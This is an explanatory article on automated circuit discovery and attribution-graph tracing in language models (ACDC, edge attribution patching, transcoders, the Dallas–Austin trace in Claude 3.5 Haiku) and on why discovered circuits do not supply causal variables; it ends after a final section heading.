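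$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. ACDC removes an edge if deleting it raises the divergence to 0.12, but keeps the next edge if deleting it would raise the divergence from 0.12 to 0.20. Since ACDC compares each deletion with the current graph, small increases can accumulate. Ten deletions that each add 0.04 would all pass, although together they add 0.40.

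Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC against circuits that people had already found by hand. One of these makes GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. On this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the manual circuit, and recovered all five types of component. On the IOI task, it took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found.

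Those nine heads didn't include the ones that lower the logit of the right answer. If the metric is the logit difference, deleting such a head improves the score, so ACDC always deletes it. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at a much lower threshold, which kept 443 edges and many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Some of those extra heads may belong in the circuit. In a small model that completes Python documentation, ACDC kept a head that the original researchers had first left out and later added to improve their circuit.

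A more serious problem is that the results depend heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separates the edges in a manual circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI it scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. They also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuits were certain. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 when it used values from contrast inputs. For language models, contrast inputs generally worked better than zeros.

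### Estimating the effect of a patch

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, and larger models have more edges as well as slower runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all the patches at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric would change if an activation changed slightly. The estimated effect of patching an edge $e$ on a metric $L$ is

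$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The clean activation comes from the original prompt and the corrupted one from the contrast prompt.

Suppose an edge carries two numbers and the metric is their product. The clean activation is (2, 1), which scores 2, and the corrupted activation is (1, 0), which scores 0, so the true effect of the patch is −2. The gradient at the clean activation is (1, 2), because the derivative of the product with respect to each number is the other number. Both numbers fall by 1, so the gradient-based estimate is −1 × 1 + −1 × 2 = −3. The estimate has the right sign but is too large in size, because it uses only the slope at the clean activation, and the slope gets shallower as the activation moves towards the corrupted one.

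Scoring every edge takes one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients. In GPT-2 small, these three passes replace about 32,000 separate runs. The researcher then sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps as many from the top as desired.

EAP's estimates are rough. In the documentation model, they were on average about twice as large as the effects of real patches and explained only 27% of the variation in those effects. EAP still matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This may be because ranking edges requires less accuracy than measuring their effects, since an edge only has to fall on the right side of the cut-off. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the graph and then running ACDC on the rest.

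However, matching a manual circuit is a weak test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) instead measured whether EAP's circuits could do the task on their own. For sentence openings such as "The keys on the cabinet", which GPT-2 small should continue with a plural verb, the circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had chosen many heads without choosing any edge that supplied them with input. Once the researchers removed these heads, the circuits with 100 and 200 edges were empty.

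### Correcting the gradient

EAP also fails where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric is the sum of two activations, capped at 2. The clean activations add up to 3 and the corrupted ones to 1, so patching both lowers the metric from 2 to 1. But a small change to the clean activations leaves their sum above the cap, so the gradient is zero and EAP scores the edges as irrelevant. KL divergence from the unpatched model causes the same problem for every edge. Before any patching, the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero.

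Hanna and colleagues solved this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs matter to a prediction. EAP-IG blends the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients:

$$s(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of the earlier component, $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient at the input of the later one, and $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts after the model has turned them into vectors. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. If the sum in the capped example moves evenly as the prompts blend, its values at those steps are 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying this average by the change of −2 gives −0.8, which is closer to the true effect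 of −1 than EAP's estimate of zero.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried. When GPT-2 small had to name the country for a capital city, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness at every circuit size. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by actual patching soon passed 0.8.

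Gradients also pick up noise as they pass back through a deep network, and averaging doesn't help with this. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the backward pass. Part of the problem is normalisation, where the network divides activations by a measure of their own size. In a simplified case, dividing 4 by its own size gives 1, and so does dividing 4.1 by its own size, so the gradient is zero even though the output came entirely from that activation. RelP (relevance patching) keeps the divisor fixed at 4, so 4.1 gives 1.025 and the effect is visible. It applies similar rules elsewhere, for example treating the attention weights as constants.

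RelP takes about as much compute as EAP. Across 100 pairs of IOI prompts, its estimates for the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of real patches, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. The improvement was smaller for attention. Users also have to choose suitable rules for each type of network.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), a method that needs no gradients. CD-T splits an activation into a part that might matter, typically its deviation from the average, and a remainder, then calculates how each part passes through later layers. On three standard tasks, it averaged 0.97 at identifying the heads in the manual circuits, on the same scale from chance (0.5) to perfect (1). It took seconds, while ACDC often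 took hours, and it can locate a head at a particular word in the sentence.

### Learning a mask

Instead of scoring edges one by one, an algorithm can learn which ones to keep together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives every edge a trainable number $z$ between 0 and 1. The later component then receives

$$\sum_u \big( z_{uv}\, a_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, a'_u \big)$$

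so an edge with $z = 0.7$ passes on 70% of its clean value and 30% of its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers to keep the model's predictions the same while pushing as many as possible towards zero. At the end, each edge is either in or out.

Edge Pruning finds circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as those from ACDC or EAP at the same faithfulness, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Edge Pruning also works on CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than the models researchers usually study with automated methods. However, it needs a training run for every task and uses a lot of memory. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reduces the work by using EAP to discard the least promising edges before Edge Pruning runs. EAP must not discard too many, because some heads, such as the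 S-inhibition heads, get low scores individually but matter in combination.

DiscoGP learns masks over individual weights as well as edges (*CircuitTree*, 2026), and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) credits it with the best reported performance. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent can find circuits for new ones without a fresh search.

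A method that optimises a mask may construct a circuit that the network doesn't contain. Conmy and colleagues ran several methods on a network whose trained weights they had scrambled, which should contain no circuit for the task. Subnetwork Probing, an early mask-learning method, still found subgraphs that partly reproduced the scrambled network's predictions, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. ACDC was less prone to this. The result is a reason to run the same check on any learned mask, though it doesn't show that Edge Pruning has the same fault.

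### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activations of the components outside it. Replacing them with zeros is simple, but a trained network may never produce zeros there, and later layers may rely on a component's usual output. Using average activations avoids this problem, and using values from a contrast prompt inserts activations that the network does produce. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

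The required faithfulness score is also a convention. Researchers generally keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches at least 80% faithfulness, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% with 1% to 2% of the edges.

The overlap between two circuits does not reliably show whether one can perform the other's task, so this has to be tested by running them. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a country's capital with one for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped.

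All these scores come from a finite sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses proofs that cover every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network and gives the pair to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. The verifier tries to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the network stay within a set distance of each other throughout the region. The search deletes a component only if the verifier can still prove this afterwards.

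On four image datasets, circuits checked only on samples stayed faithful across the whole region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits always did, and they were only slightly larger. For small images of everyday objects, they averaged 19 filters instead of 16, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. Hadad and colleagues also proved circuits faithful for a continuous range of replacement values. So far the method works only on small vision networks, because verifiers can't yet handle large language models.

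The same study clarifies what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It combines the outputs of several parts by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Part A outputs $x_2$, B and C both output $x_1$, and D outputs the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The full network outputs $x_2$. A, B and C together also output $x_2$, because B and C cancel out, and removing any one of the three breaks the circuit. But A alone outputs $x_2$ too, so testing parts one at a time can leave two unnecessary parts in the circuit. B and D together also output $x_2$, though neither does alone. The network therefore has two circuits, A alone and B with D, that share no parts and from which no part can be removed.

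Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass leaves no unnecessary components if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Their proofs can guarantee that property under certain conditions. Ordinary faithfulness scores do not guarantee it, because adding a head that works against the right answer, such as head 10.7 in the IOI circuit, can lower the score.

### Many algorithms in one workflow

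Until recently, comparing these methods meant combining separate research codebases. CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, offers thirteen discovery algorithms with a common output format, six ways to evaluate the resulting circuits, and tools for using the circuits to prune or edit a model. Ten of the algorithms are variants of attribution patching. Seth and colleagues have tested six of the thirteen across several families of language model, and the other seven only on GPT-2 and the IOI task. They recommend EAP-IG as the default. It was also generally the strongest automated method in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

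| Method | How it chooses what to keep | Cost | Contrast prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | patches each edge and measures the change | one run per edge | needed |
| EAP | change in activation times gradient | two forward passes, one backward | needed |
| EAP-IG | the same, with gradients averaged over blended prompts | about five times EAP in theory | needed |
| RelP | the same as EAP, with altered backward rules | same as EAP | needed |
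| Edge Pruning | trains a number for every edge | a training run | needed |
| IBCircuit | trains a mask that limits the information kept | a training run | not needed |
| CD-T | splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | forward passes only | not needed |

Seth and colleagues consider contrast prompts the practical bottleneck in circuit discovery. They are easy to write for IOI, where swapping a name is enough, but harder for a spreadsheet of questions and answers. This difficulty has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. CircuitKIT can use templates to build prompt pairs from a user's own data, or send unpaired data to IBCircuit or CD-T, but someone still has to decide which behaviour the data represents.

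### What the algorithms return

For the IOI task, an algorithm returns a graph with labels such as "layer 9 head 9" and perhaps a score for each edge. The graph depends on the task, the metric and usually the contrast prompts, which a person chooses. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists the threshold and the direction of patching among the other choices that affect it. The algorithm doesn't label any heads "name movers". Wang and colleagues arrived at that name by examining where the heads attend, guessing that they copy names and testing the guess.

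The researchers needed further experiments to find out what the heads pass to one another. An edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover could carry the repeated name itself ("John") or the position where it first appeared. The researchers wrote prompts that changed one but not the other, and found that both had an effect but the position had a larger one. They then patched the earlier heads that detect the repetition. Changing the position produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly, while changing only the name produced less than 8%. The position of the first "John" is a causal variable, with a range of possible values and a known effect on the answer, but the graph of heads and edges doesn't distinguish it from the name.

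## How does circuit tracing break components into features?

An attention head can carry two kinds of information on one task, as the S-inhibition heads do, and may also do something unrelated on other text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that attention heads and MLP layers play "a multitude of unrelated roles" across the text a model handles. A name that fits a head on one task can therefore be wrong on another.

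Neurons are much smaller units, but many of them also respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is non-zero for all three concepts and the second for two of them, so neither neuron represents only one concept. Circuit tracing therefore usually splits activations into features and then looks for connections between the features.

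### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature values $z$, and its decoder uses that list to build a vector as close as possible to a target $h'$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

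Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The function $f$ turns negative values into zeros. In an SAE the target is the input, so $h' = h$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a few are active on any one token. The list $z$ is often at least 32 times as long as $h$, according to the paper on *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding circuits made of features (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

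In the two-neuron example, the encoder can take the dot product of the activation with each of the three directions. For the activation (2, 0), this gives 2, −1 and −1, which $f$ turns into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features are active, but the reconstruction is only half the correct size.

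The features have no labels at first. To interpret one, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages where the feature is most active, and check which output tokens it makes more likely. A person or a language model then writes a label.

Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are SAE features. Each node has a weight for how much the model's performance would change if the feature were set to zero, and each edge has a weight for the direct effect of one feature on another. They estimated both weights from gradients, much as edge attribution patching does. Researchers have used these circuits to study subject–verb agreement and gender bias.

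SAEs show which features are present before and after an MLP layer, but not how the layer computes one set from the other. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing a feature through all of them can produce a circuit too large to study.

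### Transcoders and replacement models

A transcoder uses the same two equations, but $h$ is the input to an MLP layer and $h'$ is the layer's output. It therefore learns to approximate the layer's computation using sparse features. Researchers can then trace connections between features without going through thousands of neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the circuits, because networks often strengthen the same information over many layers. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may hide part of what the network does. The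 ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph leaves out.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. They tested the replacement model only on prompts that the original answered correctly but without high confidence, and it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of them.

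A replacement model that matches the original on half the prompts isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so circuit tracing builds a local replacement model for each prompt. It runs the original model, records the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and adds that difference back as a constant. It also holds constant the normalisation divisors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from the others. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt.

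Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. An attention head normally has two tasks, choosing where to look and copying information from there. With the choice fixed, it only multiplies what it copies by constants, so doubling a feature doubles its contribution to later features. If $a_s$ is the activation of a source feature $s$, its contribution to a target feature $t$ and the target's total input are

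$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and the residual stream. The total input to $t$ also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from error constants, which correct the reconstruction. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5 into a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error constant contributes −0.1, the total is 2.5, of which "Dallas" supplies 80%. The "Texas" feature is active if 2.5 is above its threshold.

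The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the tokens, the errors and the possible outputs. One backward pass from a target node gives the weights of all the edges leading into it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had used the same kind of linearity with ordinary transcoders to find and evaluate a circuit with one forward and one backward pass.

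### Tracing the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

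The full graph is far too large to read. Haiku's transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, so a prompt of about ten tokens has over 2,000, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune such graphs by estimating how much each node influences the output through every possible path. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges leading into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence over paths of all lengths is

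$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose "Dallas" supplies 50% of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 10% of the input to "Austin" directly. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

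A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes, and a person has to interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues labeled each feature by looking at the text that activated it, and grouped features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part doesn't matter for this prompt, so the feature belongs with the others about Texas.

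The resulting diagram contains both steps. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group of "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of the word "Austin". The diagram also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that operates alongside the two-step route.

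### Testing the diagram

The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

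They then tried to change the state from Texas to California. To find features for California, they traced a second prompt, which asked for the capital of the state containing Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" group in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" group, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, though some, in which the inserted features did not represent a US state, needed stronger activation.

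This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. But some of the agreement with the diagram was almost certain in advance. The experiments held the attention patterns constant, so the direct effect of one feature on the next depended on the same weights the researchers had used to draw the edge. The informative results are the effects further along the chain, especially the effect on Haiku's answer.

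The swap resembles an interchange intervention in which the variable is the state. But an interchange intervention copies whatever activation the source prompt produces, whereas Lindsey and colleagues chose which features to insert and how strongly to activate them. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They often have to push feature activations well below zero to change an answer, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

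### How long it takes

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) write in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating a graph in full can take one to two researcher-hours. Lindsey and colleagues, whom they cite, write that a trained person can see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, but that testing it can take longer. These times apply when the method works, and it gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

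Researchers train the transcoder separately, once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The *circuit-tracer* library lets other researchers reuse existing transcoders on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users supply only a prompt and don't have to write the contrast prompts that most circuit discovery algorithms require.

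The researchers spend much of their time grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this by clustering features with similar connections or effects, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Several teams returned to the problem in 2026.

### Hypotheses from the graph

Attribution graphs can suggest hypotheses that researchers would not have proposed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing those features changed the final word.

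Haiku also adds two-digit numbers differently from the school method. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths through the model. One path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Other paths estimate that the sum is near 92. Together they give 95. Their description of these paths does not include a carry, the variable that Mueller and colleagues looked for in Llama and Gemma.

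The last-digit path has an intermediate step, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Some such step is necessary. Before its threshold, a feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, say $g(x) + k(y)$. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions in those two cases add up to the same total as the contributions for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

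$$[g(1)+k(4)] + [g(2)+k(3)] = [g(1)+k(3)] + [g(2)+k(4)]$$

With a threshold of zero, both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

Experiments mostly supported the account of separate paths but did not match it exactly. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

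The researchers also made many mistakes when they labelled the addition features from samples of ordinary text. For example, they labelled a feature for "6 and 9" as "the sum ends in 5" because text where it was active often continued with such a sum. They could correct the label because they could check how the feature responded to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature about harmful requests or legal text cannot be checked on every possible input.

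### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Transcoders and SAEs would be unnecessary if the network's own neurons gave equally small circuits. Most researchers assumed they didn't, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of each MLP layer, in which the neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before mixing. They suggest these work better because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that the coordinates of the mixed output lack.

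They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B using sentence openings that require a singular or plural verb, such as "The parents". Switching to the unmixed activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Also replacing integrated gradients with RelP, the attribution method that alters the backward pass, made them about as small as SAE circuits. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and disabling them removed almost all of the behaviour.

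Few neurons did not mean few connections, however. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges as well, they needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness.

The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama. Tracing returned 257 neurons. A separate automated system had already described each one, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the ones found in Haiku, although the model and the units are different. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed Llama's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made Llama name the state instead of its capital.

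Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, but they may be harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features scored substantially better than neurons on automated tests of interpretability. Their comparison only removed weakly active neurons, though, and Arora and colleagues point out that it never used neurons in the tracing algorithm. The 23 neurons were also selected from 257, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

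### Why a head looks where it does

Attribution graphs treat the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain them. This makes some graphs useless. For example, when Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, not why the model attended to the earlier one.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer such questions. A head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions, the one doing the looking (the query) and the one it might look at (the key). If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at those positions, the score is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. Writing each residual stream as a sum of features splits the score into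 one term for each pair of features:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,\,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the query and the key, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to that key position.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads have already copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which gives that position a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the relevant heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found heads that attend to a "correct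 answer" feature. Moving that feature to a wrong option changed Haiku's choice.

The extension loses some of the precision of transcoder graphs. The number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues placed SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and traced only from one layer to the next. As a result, the effects of features through MLP layers are no longer linear. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, although attention depends on how the scores at all positions compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts.

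### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes in an attribution graph affect other nodes, but the graph can't explain them because no edges lead into them. They are a minor problem for the Dallas prompt but can hide a whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals and misspelled words to ask Haiku for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

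Matching the model's output on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the replacement model works the same way. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of disabling features in the real model, averaged over 20 prompts. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features matter, but less reliable for long chains of effects.

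A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are suppressed by features for well-known people. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore does not show the suppressed features. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

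Each graph covers a single prompt, which is the most important limit for finding causal variables. Features that seem general may apply only in some contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a "say during" group has to contain different features for different prompts. The Dallas graph likewise has a group for Texas but none for California, because the prompt has nothing to do with California. Lindsey and colleagues found the California group by tracing the Oakland prompt, and recognised for themselves that the two groups play the same role.

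## Why does a discovered circuit not supply its own causal variables?

A causal variable has a range of possible values, and the "Texas" group in the Dallas graph represents only one of them. To turn the graph into a causal model, someone has to notice that "Texas" on one prompt and "California" on another are two values of the same variable, which neither prompt's graph shows.

### City, State, Capital

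The Dallas graph suggests a high-level model with three variables:

$$\text{State} = s(\text{City}), \qquad \text{Capital} = c(\text{State})$$

City is the city named in the prompt, the table $s$ gives each city's state, and the table $c$ gives each state's capital. Dallas gives Texas, and Texas gives Austin. If an intervention sets State to California, City is still Dallas, but the model predicts Sacramento.

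The causal variable State has several properties that a node or a group of nodes lacks. One is a specified location in the network, meaning the parts that jointly carry it. A circuit graph lists many features related to Texas, at several layers and tokens, but does not show which features belong to which variable.

State also has fifty possible values and takes exactly one at a time, but "Texas" and "California" features can be active together. Lindsey and colleagues changed Haiku's answer to Sacramento with two edits, suppressing one group of features and activating another. In the causal model, the same intervention only changes the value of State.

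The rule $s$ has to cover every city, but the weight on the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" gives no prediction for Oakland. Writing the rule also requires decisions that a graph does not require. For example, Oregon and Maine each have a Portland, so $s$ needs a convention for "Portland" or has to exclude it.

Finally, a causal model needs a stated set of inputs on which it is supposed to hold. Component names often come without one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers studying the indirect object task had called a "previous-token head". Across 150 examples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

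### Who does each step

Building the State variable requires tracing prompts about many states, joining the groups that play the same role, and checking that swapping one value for another gives the right capital. With one city per state, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs to check. A computer can run these swaps easily once someone has defined them.

| Step | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Choose the behaviour and write the prompts | a person, sometimes with templates |
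| Trace a graph for each prompt | a tool |
| Group the features that represent Texas | mostly a person, with some recent tools |
| Recognise Texas and California as values of one variable | a person |
| List the values and write the rules $s$ and $c$ | a person |
| Find where the network carries State | a tool, such as DAS, once the rules exist |
| Swap values and count the correct capitals | a tool |
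| Decide which inputs the model covers | a person |

So "largely manual" describes the middle of the process but not the steps on either side. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, writing that automated methods have made circuits easier to find, while explaining the components "remains largely manual and difficult to scale". This manual work can be slow even for one graph. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* grew partly out of several days its author spent printing activations from the Dallas example and annotating them by hand.

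Automatic grouping doesn't necessarily produce variables either. *ADAG* (2026), a system that groups and describes the parts of attribution graphs, returned clusters with labels such as "Indiana geography" and "not[Honolulu]" for questions about state capitals. The first is close to a single value of the variable State, but the second suppresses certain answers, so it isn't a value of State.

### Swapping states on many prompts

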